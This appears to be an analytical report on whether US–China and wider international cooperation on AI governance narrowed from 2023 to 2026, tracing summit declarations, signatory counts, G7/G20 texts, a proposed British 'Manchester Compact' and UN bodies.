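# Is international cooperation on AI narrowing? The evidence from 2023 to 2026

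## What a closing window would look like

International cooperation on artificial intelligence means governments acting together on how states and companies build, test and use it. They may agree on joint statements, share information, set common rules or check one another's conduct. The subject became a regular part of diplomacy in November 2023, when the United Kingdom held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Much of the concern since then has been about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because such a model can do harm far from the country that built it. The United States and China matter most. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites UN findings that the United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly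 15%.

Many officials and researchers say the window for cooperation is closing. The window is a period in which governments, especially those of the United States and China, could reach a meaningful agreement on AI that would be harder to reach later. It narrows when such an agreement becomes less likely, or when the best agreement they could reach becomes weaker.

### Forms of agreement, and ten dates

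A declaration is a joint political statement that creates no legal duties. A treaty legally binds the states that ratify it, but it can still require little of them. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, describes the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights as the first legally binding AI treaty, but adds that it lacks a robust mechanism for compliance reporting and enforcement. A standing body has members and a mandate that continue between meetings. One example is the UN Scientific Panel, whose 40 experts report evidence on AI to member states. A bilateral channel connects two governments directly, for regular talks or for emergencies. Only those two governments need to agree to it, and either can stop using it.

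The main events since 2023 include all of these forms except the treaty:

- 1–2 November 2023: governments meet at Bletchley Park, where the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) places the start of the global summit series. Twenty-eight countries and the EU back the Bletchley Declaration, China among them, as Hajdari notes in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026).
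- 2024: American and Chinese officials hold their first government talks on AI, in Geneva. The talks brought no meaningful progress, in the judgment of Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*.
- November 2024: Presidents Biden and Xi agree in Lima that a human being should make any decision to use a nuclear weapon, an episode with which China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* opens.
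- February 2025: sixty signatories support a statement at the Paris summit, and the United States and the United Kingdom refuse, as Torchio (2025) recounts in *The Paris Summit*.
- December 2025: the United States launches Pax Silica, a group of states that coordinates supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals.
- February 2026: the New Delhi summit produces a voluntary declaration that over 80 countries endorse, by the count of the magazine Civil Society.
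- 6–7 July 2026: the UN Global Dialogue, a forum on AI governance open to all member states, meets for the first time, in Geneva.
- 17 July 2026: twenty-nine countries sign the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a China-led body based in Shanghai.
- 25 September 2026: the White House announces a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents. Beijing calls the talks the China–US AI Dialogue, as the two official texts in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show.
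- 19 November 2026: Presidents Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

### Three claims in one phrase

People who speak of a closing window may mean any of three things. They may mean that governments cooperate less than they used to, or that agreement is getting harder to reach, however much governments cooperate now. The strongest claim is that if governments miss this chance, it will not come back.

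Signatures and texts can settle whether cooperation has declined, but evidence that it is getting harder has to concern interests, trust or the number of parties. *The Window Before the Workarounds* describes one way it could get harder. Only about two dozen laboratories in the two countries work at the frontier, and the institutions that govern them are still young enough to shape. In ordinary trade, commercial links between the two countries have grown too entrenched for tariffs and similar tools to work. China Focus expects the same to happen in AI as firms build commercial networks of their own. This is a reason to expect more difficulty later, but it doesn't show that cooperation has already declined or that the opportunity will be lost permanently, since governments do sometimes regulate entrenched industries.

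The claims can also point in opposite directions. Governments might meet more often each year while becoming less likely to reach the agreement they need. Or a round of talks might fail but leave governments better placed for the next one.

### Four positions

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has said repeatedly that the window is closing. He used those words to the Security Council in September 2025, as Mishra reported in *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council* (2025). He made the case most fully when he opened the Global Dialogue in July 2026, in a speech published as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. He said the door is still open, but "it will not stay open long." He argued that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can keep up with, while public institutions "were built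 to govern machines that follow commands." He also warned that a handful of companies and countries hold the computing power, data and talent, that this concentration becomes more entrenched the longer others wait, and that some lines, once crossed, "cannot be uncrossed." A few days earlier, at the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he had said that every advance AI makes before states agree on common rules leaves governments and the public with less influence over the result.

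These are arguments that cooperation gets harder with time and that the opportunity can be lost permanently. Guterres does not claim that cooperation has declined, and in the same speech he welcomed 193 nations taking part together. His warning has no date, so nothing that happened between September 2025 and July 2026 could have refuted it. On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, he urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this would include common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). This is a deadline for action rather than a forecast, but readers can check in November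 2027 whether states met it.

In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) of Digital Futures Lab claim a decline more plainly. They write that avenues for cooperation among states and other groups "are shrinking rapidly", and treat the Dialogue as a rare exception. They point out that a few actors hold the capital and decision-making power, that the UN has no legal authority to turn talk into enforceable commitments, and that the United States stayed outside the Dialogue or at its edge. The latter is more accurate, since Tanner and colleagues record that a White House adviser spoke there. Aneja and Gupta do not count the avenues for cooperation, so the decline is a premise that still needs evidence.

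Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, took nearly the opposite view of the US–China relationship in May 2026. He argued that the Geneva talks of 2024 failed because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. China had since put more into AI safety. Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, with results that a cofounder of the American company Anthropic described as similar to his company's. Frontier models had begun to find security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Singer expected Chinese models to do the same soon. Each government therefore had reason to fear misuse that neither could contain alone.

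"There will never be a good time for U.S.-China AI diplomacy," Singer writes, but 2026 is "a much better time than 2024." He wants talks on how to test models for extreme risks. He rejects any trade of chips for safety promises, and calls a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable. In his account, the window is opening rather than reopening, because a useful conversation was impossible before. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) suggests that the dialogue could begin even more modestly, with the two countries sharing information about risks and not expecting to reach agreement.

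Other writers think that cooperation is changing form, from universal statements to blocs, expert groups and narrow deals. In *Beyond the AI arms race* (2026), Aleksei Turbov of the University of Cambridge argues that Western policymakers, fixed on an arms race, overlook a governance system spread across many forums. These forums, Turbov writes, align on using AI to solve shared problems without insisting on uniform rules. *Do AI summits work?* (2026), from the London institute Chatham House, is more guarded. It concedes that there has "never been a harder time" for global cooperation on AI governance, and that many efforts are non-starters without Washington and Beijing. It also argues that the big summits are too crowded, with too many agendas, to produce agreement, but that smaller expert or regional meetings could develop solutions for larger gatherings to spread later, a path it calls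 "splintering to scale".

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* makes the case for narrow convergence. Rules in California, New York and China all call for developers to report serious incidents, and several frameworks share the idea that models should be tested for the gravest dangers before release. This is real common ground, but it consists of similar domestic rules that create no obligations between governments. Blocs also have a drawback for a state with little capacity of its own. It faces "a menu of blocs", in the words of a critical essay from the Geneva Graduate Institute, and its only influence may be choosing among them.

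The last position is that early cooperation was too shallow for its loss to matter. Martha Bennett, an analyst at the advisory firm Forrester, told The Next Web after Bletchley that the declaration would have no "real impact on how AI is regulated." Csernatoni, a fellow at Carnegie Europe, wrote in October 2024 of "summit pageantry", meaning prominent meetings that often yield only symbolic declarations and voluntary promises. She also foresaw that the coming US election might lead signatories to reverse course. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went further in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, calling the Paris statement "actively worse than nothing". If he is right, the American and British refusals to sign it were no loss.

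Csernatoni does not conclude that the loss is harmless. She calls Bletchley an important first step and says that voluntary commitments play a crucial role while the rules for a technology are still new. The loss is harmless only if shallow agreements do not grow into deeper ones, and three years is a short time in which to find out. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) still think the summits are worth repairing, with a durable secretariat and separate technical meetings.

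### Four measures

Four measures help distinguish these positions. Breadth is how many states take part in an arrangement and whether they include both the United States and China. Depth is how much the arrangement requires of its members, from shared words to binding duties that somebody checks. Attention to severe risks is whether governments address dangers such as AI-assisted biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. Survival is whether an arrangement still works after a member's government changes.

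Breadth and depth need separate scores because one can rise while the other falls. Suppose ten states, including the United States and China, agree to test every frontier model before release and to let inspectors from the other nine see the results. Two years later they let the agreement lapse, and eighty states sign a statement that AI should be safe and benefit everyone. Breadth has risen from ten states to eighty, but depth has fallen because the statement requires neither testing nor inspection, a loss that a count of signatures would miss.

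One reason to expect this pattern is that a text requiring every state's consent tends to shrink to what the least willing state will accept. Analysts at Chatham House see this danger in the UN's consensus process. The summit series already shows something similar. Participation has grown, but Velasco and colleagues find that the series still relies on informal structures and agendas set by each host.

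The holders of the four positions did not write forecasts in these terms. The predictions below follow from their reasons.

| Position | Breadth | Depth | Severe risks | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The window is closing | Fewer new arrangements include both the US and China | Stuck at shared words while AI advances | Warnings multiply, but joint commitments do not | Arrangements lapse and nobody replaces them |
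| It has reopened | Small, since two governments are enough to start | Grows on a few subjects, such as testing and incidents | At the centre of the talks | Talks outlast the leaders who began them, because the danger remains |
| Cooperation is changing form | Universal texts fade and smaller groups multiply | Grows inside the smaller groups | Handled in narrow deals and expert meetings | One government's exit ends one arrangement and leaves the others |
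| Early cooperation was too shallow to matter | Wide, but a poor guide to anything | Low from the start, so there is little to lose | Named in texts, with no effect on conduct | Texts lapse easily and practice stays the same |

Some findings would fit almost every row. For example, if later summit texts contain less on severe risks than the Bletchley Declaration did, that would count only against a reopening, and not even against that if Washington and Beijing take up the subject between themselves. Whether small groups take on real obligations is more informative. Cooperation has moved if WAICO, Pax Silica or the US–China talks produce duties that members carry out, but it has probably shrunk if they produce only more statements. The test of whether the early agreements were too shallow to matter is whether any government or company behaved differently because of a text, and stopped when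 support for the text fell away.

### The limits of a three-year record

Three years of evidence can show a trend, but only tentatively. The period includes only a handful of summits, each shaped by its host, and one change of administration in Washington, in January 2025. A drop in cooperation after that date could be the start of a long decline or the effect of a single election, and the timing alone is not enough to tell which.

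The same record cannot by itself show that a chance to cooperate is gone for good, because that depends on all the years to come. Between 1960 and 1962, a summit between the United States and the Soviet Union collapsed in Paris, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests, the Berlin Wall went up and the Cuban missile crisis broke out. Yet in 1963 the two governments set up a hotline and signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* draws on this history to argue that adversaries can cooperate where both see the same catastrophe ahead. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published after the Paris AI summit, likewise describes a downturn that might be followed by recoveries.

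The case for permanent loss is strongest where the analogy does not hold. Some steps in AI are hard to reverse. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone may keep a copy, whatever governments later sign. The UN Scientific Panel also warned in its first report that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it. These arguments depend on how the technology works and spreads. Signatures, votes and meetings can show whether governments are using the time they have, but not how much is left.

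## What governments signed at the AI summits

Governments have held four global summits on AI since November 2023, each under a different name: the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Each ended with at least one joint declaration.

The first summit produced *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Six months later in Seoul, a small group of leaders adopted a declaration (UK government, 2024), and a larger group of ministers issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) the next day. The AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris closed with a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi closed with a declaration on seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency and access to computing.

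| Text | Signatories | US, UK and China | Severe risks | Dates and bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 states and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | All three | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or loss of control; names cybersecurity and biotechnology | A further meeting in 2024; support for a research network |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 states and the EU | US and UK | Treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals | Next summit in France; an annex backs public AI safety institutes |
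| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 states and the EU | US and UK | Promises shared thresholds for unacceptable risk | Proposals on thresholds before the Paris summit |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | China only | None; mentions risks to "information integrity" | A public-interest AI platform; an energy observatory; support for two new UN bodies |
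| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 states, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | All three | None; mentions "potential security aspects" | No dates; several voluntary platforms |

The United States and China both signed the first and last of these texts, at Bletchley and New Delhi. Of the two, only the United States signed in Seoul and only China signed in Paris. Support therefore narrowed and then broadened again, and the New Delhi text lists about three times as many states as Bletchley's.

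China's absence from the Seoul texts was also less of a break than it looks. At Bletchley, China took part in the general discussion of risk, but on the second day a smaller group met without it to discuss the testing of new models. The chair's statement from that session, *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries and the EU, together with companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The same ten countries and the EU later adopted the Seoul Declaration.

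### Settling the counts

Published totals for Paris and New Delhi differ, mainly because some of them include international organisations and some lists grew later.

The best count of states that signed the Paris statement is 58, from the Canadian government's copy, which lists 60 signatories in all. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, gives the total as 61 countries and regional blocs. The copy on the Digital Watch website, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has 73 entries because it includes UN bodies, research institutes and at least one company. It also lists Estonia twice and leaves out Cambodia. Counting Estonia twice might also explain why the CSIS total is one higher than the Canadian one, but this is a guess.

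The New Delhi Declaration had 88 endorsements when the summit closed and now has 92. When the text appeared on Saturday 21 February 2026, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The two organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. An early official list from the AI Impact Summit (2026) has 89 names because Bangladesh had joined. Costa Rica and Guatemala followed, and on 24 February India announced a total of 91, as IANS reported in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Colombia has since joined, and the Indian foreign ministry's list now has 92 names, 90 of them states.

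Of the 28 states that signed at Bletchley, 22 also signed in Paris. The absence of the United States and the United Kingdom got the most attention, but Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are also missing from the Paris list. Twenty-six of the 28 endorsed the New Delhi text, all except Nigeria and Türkiye. A government's absence from a list is weak evidence that it disagreed with the text unless it explained why it didn't sign, and in Paris only two governments did so prominently.

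### Severe risks drop out of the texts

The Bletchley Declaration says frontier models could do great harm if people deliberately misuse them or if developers fail to keep them in line with human intentions. The signatories wrote that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to test their models and be open about their plans. Governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in response, "collaborating as appropriate". The language is soft, and the only commitment with a date is to meet again in 2024. Governments did meet that year, and the call for shared evidence led to the International AI Safety Report.

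The Seoul ministers went further, committing to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards and to make their testing regimes compatible, as Computer Weekly reported in *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*. They aimed to have proposals to discuss before the Paris summit. Agreed thresholds would have given governments a common standard for judging when a company had taken unacceptable risks.

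The Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not explain what happened to them. It commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits, notes the voluntary commitments made there, and then discusses information integrity. Governments may have continued the work elsewhere, for example among their testing institutes, but their leaders dropped it. This is the clearest case in the four summits' texts of governments setting themselves a task on severe risks and not returning to it.

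At Paris, however, cooperation deepened on other topics. Nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Germany, founded a platform to fund and support AI in the public interest. The summit statement also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and announced a network of observatories on jobs. It was more concrete on these subjects than the Bletchley Declaration had been on any.

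The New Delhi Declaration does not mention severe risk. The word "risk" occurs 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, once in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi Declaration, which also omits "safety" but uses "voluntary" ten times. Its passage closest to Bletchley's concerns says that a deeper understanding of potential security aspects "remains important", and recognises "industry-led voluntary measures". It also recognises a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that anyone may use.

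Counting words is a crude method, and a government can care about a danger without mentioning it in a summit text. But the signatories negotiated the wording of these declarations, and their promises and the names of the summits changed in the same direction as the wording.

### The companies' promises in Seoul

A signature on a declaration shows only that a government is willing to be seen agreeing with it. The summit declarations commit governments to so little that there is not much to check in how they behave afterwards. The Seoul summit did produce one set of promises with a deadline and a visible product, but companies made them.

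Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Zhipu AI from China and Mistral AI from France. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework had to set out the threshold at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, how the company would test for those risks, and what it would do to keep them below the threshold. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its own threshold.

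Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted 12 companies with published frameworks, none of them Chinese. METR counted no published framework from eight of the signatories.

It is harder to say whether the Seoul commitments caused these frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit, so the summit can have influenced at most nine. Several of the nine, including those of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, appeared within days of the Paris deadline, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. Later frameworks are weaker evidence, because a California law passed in 2025 requires the largest developers to publish one. Publishing a framework also doesn't show that a company follows it. Even so, the frameworks are the best evidence from the summits that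 a non-binding text changed what anyone did.

Companies made new voluntary commitments in New Delhi on data about how people use AI and on better tests of models in different languages (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, 2026). These commitments did not renew the Seoul promises on severe risks.

### Why two governments refused in Paris

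At the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, three weeks into the Trump administration, Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and objected to foreign governments tightening rules on American technology companies. A year later, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the White House adviser described the speech's purpose as a shift "from safety to opportunity".

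Vance's speech is better evidence of the administration's general view than of why it refused to sign. The Paris statement contained very little about safety in the Bletchley sense, so an objection to "hand-wringing" would have been a better reason to reject the Bletchley Declaration. The administration is more likely to have objected to other parts of the Paris text, in which the signatories wanted to avoid market concentration, make AI sustainable for the planet, strengthen international governance, and set up a UN dialogue and scientific panel. Vance did not address these passages one by one, so we can only infer which mattered most to Washington.

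The British government had nearly the opposite complaint. According to CSIS, its spokesperson told the Financial Times that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address national security. CSIS concludes that the two governments refused to sign for very different reasons. Britain also cited the "national interest", as Agence Europe reports in *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*.

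Britain's complaint about security matches a real gap in the Paris statement. A note at the head of the statement limits it to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", and Britain had signed the earlier texts. But a text on civil AI can still deal with national security, as the Bletchley Declaration did by covering the misuse of general-purpose models for cyberattacks and biological harm.

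If both governments gave their real reasons, their refusals are evidence of different things. The United States refused because its new government disliked the project, and this reduced the breadth of cooperation. Britain refused because it thought the text had too little depth, so it might well sign something stronger. Its decision in New Delhi a year later makes that interpretation less certain.

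### The American signature in New Delhi

On 20 February 2026, Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The next day, the United States and China both endorsed the summit's declaration. Either the United States had rejoined the process it left in Paris, or the declaration no longer contained anything it objected to.

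The United States signed the New Delhi declaration, but this does not show that it had changed its position, because the text leaves out almost everything the country had refused to accept in Paris a year earlier. The declaration does not mention the United Nations, market concentration, gender equality, human rights or governance. It refers to energy-efficient AI, where the Paris statement referred to sustainability for people and the planet. It also includes a commitment to respect national sovereignty, which was the American theme that week. The White House's own summary, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), presents the rejection of global governance as a way to pursue "real AI sovereignty".

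It is less clear that American pressure removed substance from the declaration. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces a draft from 10 February, before the summit began, that is nearly identical to the final version. The draft was already voluntary throughout and had nothing on severe risks, and the later changes only corrected grammar and spelling. Negotiators are therefore unlikely to have cut the text down at the last minute, although Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that it came out a day late.

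So the content was settled at least eleven days before the text appeared. The draft is marked "revised", so the United States may have objected to an earlier version. But India also had its own reasons to write a text like this. A large developing country would be expected to put access to computing, skills and economic growth first, and a host that wants many signatories has good reason to leave out anything that might deter a country from signing. The final list of signatories includes Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel.

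The British signature supports the same conclusion. The New Delhi text offers less on governance than the Paris statement and only a phrase on security. If Britain refused to sign in Paris because of concerns about governance and security, it had more reason to refuse in New Delhi. It may have signed because the New Delhi text says too little about governance to be unclear about it. Or it may have preferred not to sign without the United States in 2025 and been free to sign with it in 2026. The public statements do not settle which explanation is right, but they are grounds for some caution about taking a government's stated reasons as a full account.

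The second reading is therefore much stronger, with one qualification. The United States could easily have declined to sign the declaration again, but it sent a delegation that included two under secretaries and signed alongside China. This small change from Paris shows that the United States was willing to agree publicly with most of the world about access and growth, but it did not advance cooperation on severe risks.

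### The G7 and the G20

Smaller groups of governments have also issued texts on AI. The Group of Seven, which does not include China, began its Hiroshima process in 2023 under Japan's presidency and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly rich states, then built a reporting framework around the code. Companies answer a common set of questions about how they identify and manage risks, and anyone can read the answers.

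This deepens cooperation modestly, because it produces information that outsiders can compare. It has also survived a change of government in Washington, at least at the working level, and the framework was updated in May 2026. But G7 leaders left it out of the texts they issued at their summit in Évian the next month. American priorities in the group had changed by then. Kratsios had opened a meeting of G7 technology ministers in Montréal by urging governments to remove regulatory obstacles to AI, according to Fox News.

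The United States has been more active in the G20, which it chairs in 2026 and which includes China, Russia and the EU. Before a ministers' meeting in North Carolina in September, a White House official said that Washington would press members not to set up new AI oversight bodies, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*. Two days later the ministers agreed on the Carolina Principles, which call for rules sector by sector and advise against new regulators for AI. The principles also ask governments to work more closely with industry in vetting new technology and to consider the downsides of delay, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). The meeting also produced *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), on productivity, industry and work.

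Every G20 member, including China, backed the principles, as TechRepublic reported in *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. The principles favour rules on demonstrated harms over rules on hypothetical ones. In a count of agreements, this is a success because the United States and China signed the same text on how to govern AI, but they agreed to limit new regulation. It also shows that the Trump administration will accept multilateral texts that carry its own position.

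### The Manchester Compact

Switzerland is due to host the next summit in the Bletchley series, in Geneva in 2027. Britain has chosen the G20 for its own attempt to put severe risks back on the agenda. It takes over the G20 presidency from the United States for 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September 2026 that he would use it to seek a global agreement on AI, with Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

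Burnham gave the plan a name and some content on 30 November, when he appeared before a committee of MPs. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact":

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public are informed.
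- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's main worry is that AI systems may soon improve themselves with little or no human direction. He said that the heads of AI companies and the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, had given him reason to think so. He also offered other countries the institute's expertise.

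The first and last guardrails address the Bletchley Declaration's two dangers, loss of control and misuse. The middle two would go further than Bletchley. In 2023 governments encouraged developers to be transparent and to test their models, whereas the compact would have them report incidents and let independent experts check their work. How much depth this adds depends on details the government has not publicly settled, such as who the experts would be and what would happen to a developer that refused them.

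In a Chatham House analysis, *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead on this but needs the United States and China on board. Politico describes further difficulties, according to a summary by the Greek news site Enikos, *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). Britain has to reconcile American reservations with Chinese ambitions on a short timetable, while technology companies issue warnings and its own government is divided. Some of Burnham's colleagues with more technical knowledge reportedly mocked him in WhatsApp groups after he said how much the subject had changed during his four months in office.

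According to Politico, Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash. The comparison is imperfect because Brown's counterparts had just watched banks fail, while the loss of control that Burnham fears has not happened. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) examines how a crisis could lead to global coordination, which suggests that coordination may be hard to achieve without one. Burnham did point to a recent cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which he said AI tools appeared to have made possible. But that attack hit one country, and investigators were still working on the cause.

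Britain also has a consistency problem. In September, as a G20 member, it backed the Carolina Principles, which favour a focus on demonstrated harms and advise against new regulators. Twelve weeks later it asked the G20 to act on a harm that nobody has yet demonstrated. The two positions are compatible if existing bodies do the checking. Britain already has the AI Security Institute, but most G20 members have nothing of comparable size. Britain has not legislated at home either. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that it wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. Other governments may ask why they should accept independent checks that Britain has not yet written into its own law.

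Neither the United States nor China appears to have responded publicly to the compact by 5 December 2026, so earlier statements are the only guide to their likely responses. China's position on the substance is close to Burnham's. In September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). But the spokesperson also said that China supports the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, and the G20 is a much smaller group.

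Tension between China and Britain is a further difficulty. In early November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called it "highly likely" that China would routinely use AI in hacking by 2028. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that such accusations damage Britain's credibility "when it comes to cooperation on global AI security governance", as Xinhua reported in *China expresses grave concern over speculative accusation brought by UK* (2026). The ministry was not responding to the compact, which Burnham announced almost four weeks later, but the dispute makes it harder for Britain to act as an honest broker.

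The American position is less settled than the Carolina Principles suggest. During the September meeting the Commerce Department and the White House's technology office disagreed over AI strategy, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026). In November President Trump agreed with President Xi on "minimum guardrails", so he does not object to every limit. The G20 leaders' summit in Florida in December 2026 should give an early sign of where the American position is heading. Britain has promised that the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the leaders meet. President Trump, as host, will present the Carolina Principles for them to adopt.

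## Votes and new bodies at the United Nations

The United Nations is the only forum in which every state has a seat, and China calls it the main channel for governing AI. Its work on civilian AI runs through the General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote. The Assembly's resolutions on AI do not bind states, but the Assembly can create bodies, appoint their members and decide whether they continue. It has created two AI bodies since August 2025. Autonomous weapons have a separate track with its own votes.

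### Two resolutions and a compact

On 21 March 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, a general text on AI led by the United States. Sierra Leone's foreign minister later told the Security Council that 120 states had co-sponsored it, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He described it as a common framework for safe, secure and trustworthy AI, under which AI should comply with the UN Charter and not be used to undermine peace or repress human rights. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions cite the resolution as support for banning or suspending AI systems that pose unacceptable risks to human rights.

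China led the second resolution, 78/311, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024. It dealt with capacity-building, which means helping developing countries acquire the skills, data and computing power to use AI and develop their own. Pakistan's defence minister called the resolution the first multilaterally agreed blueprint for AI capacity-building.

In 2024 the General Assembly adopted both the American and the Chinese resolutions on AI without a vote, though either government could have requested one on the other's text. The American resolution focused on trustworthy systems and the Chinese one on access, but neither government treated this difference as a reason to oppose the other.

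The Global Digital Compact followed on 22 September 2024, as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, governments decided to set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Both ideas had come from an advisory body appointed by the Secretary-General, as AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) recounts. Governments left the membership, powers and timetable of the two bodies for later negotiation.

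### The terms of resolution 79/325

Spain and Costa Rica led those negotiations, which took eleven months. The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution 79/325, published as *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), on 26 August 2025.

| | UN Scientific Panel | UN Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity for three years | Governments, with companies, researchers and civil society |
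| Task | Assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss cooperation and share good practice on seven subjects, from safety to open-source models |
| Meetings | Up to two exchanges a year with the General Assembly | Up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York |
| Product | One summary report a year, with thematic briefs if needed | A summary written by two co-chairs |

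Neither body can issue rules or inspect anything. The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it may describe a danger but not tell governments how to respond. The UN secretariat has to support both bodies within its existing resources, though states, companies and foundations may add voluntary contributions if these are made public.

Both bodies are also confined to civilian AI, and negotiators tightened this limit during drafting. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a June draft, attached the limit to the Compact. The 17 July draft attached it directly to the panel and the Dialogue, and the final text keeps that wording. The limit creates a practical difficulty because a hospital and an army can use the same general-purpose model. Guterres told the Geneva meeting that the Dialogue is about civilian AI, "but AI does not respect that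 line."

### From consensus to a recorded vote

The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, seven months into the Trump administration. Spain's Foreign Ministry, in *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), took the consensus as a sign of "broad support from the international community". The European Union said it showed that the UN was still relevant.

There were already signs that the agreement was weaker than this. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that speaks jointly with China, said that other states should not mistake its flexibility in the negotiations for a compromise on its priorities. *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the UN's account of the meeting, records no objection from the United States. On the same day, however, the United States demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation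 with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and lost by 114 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions.

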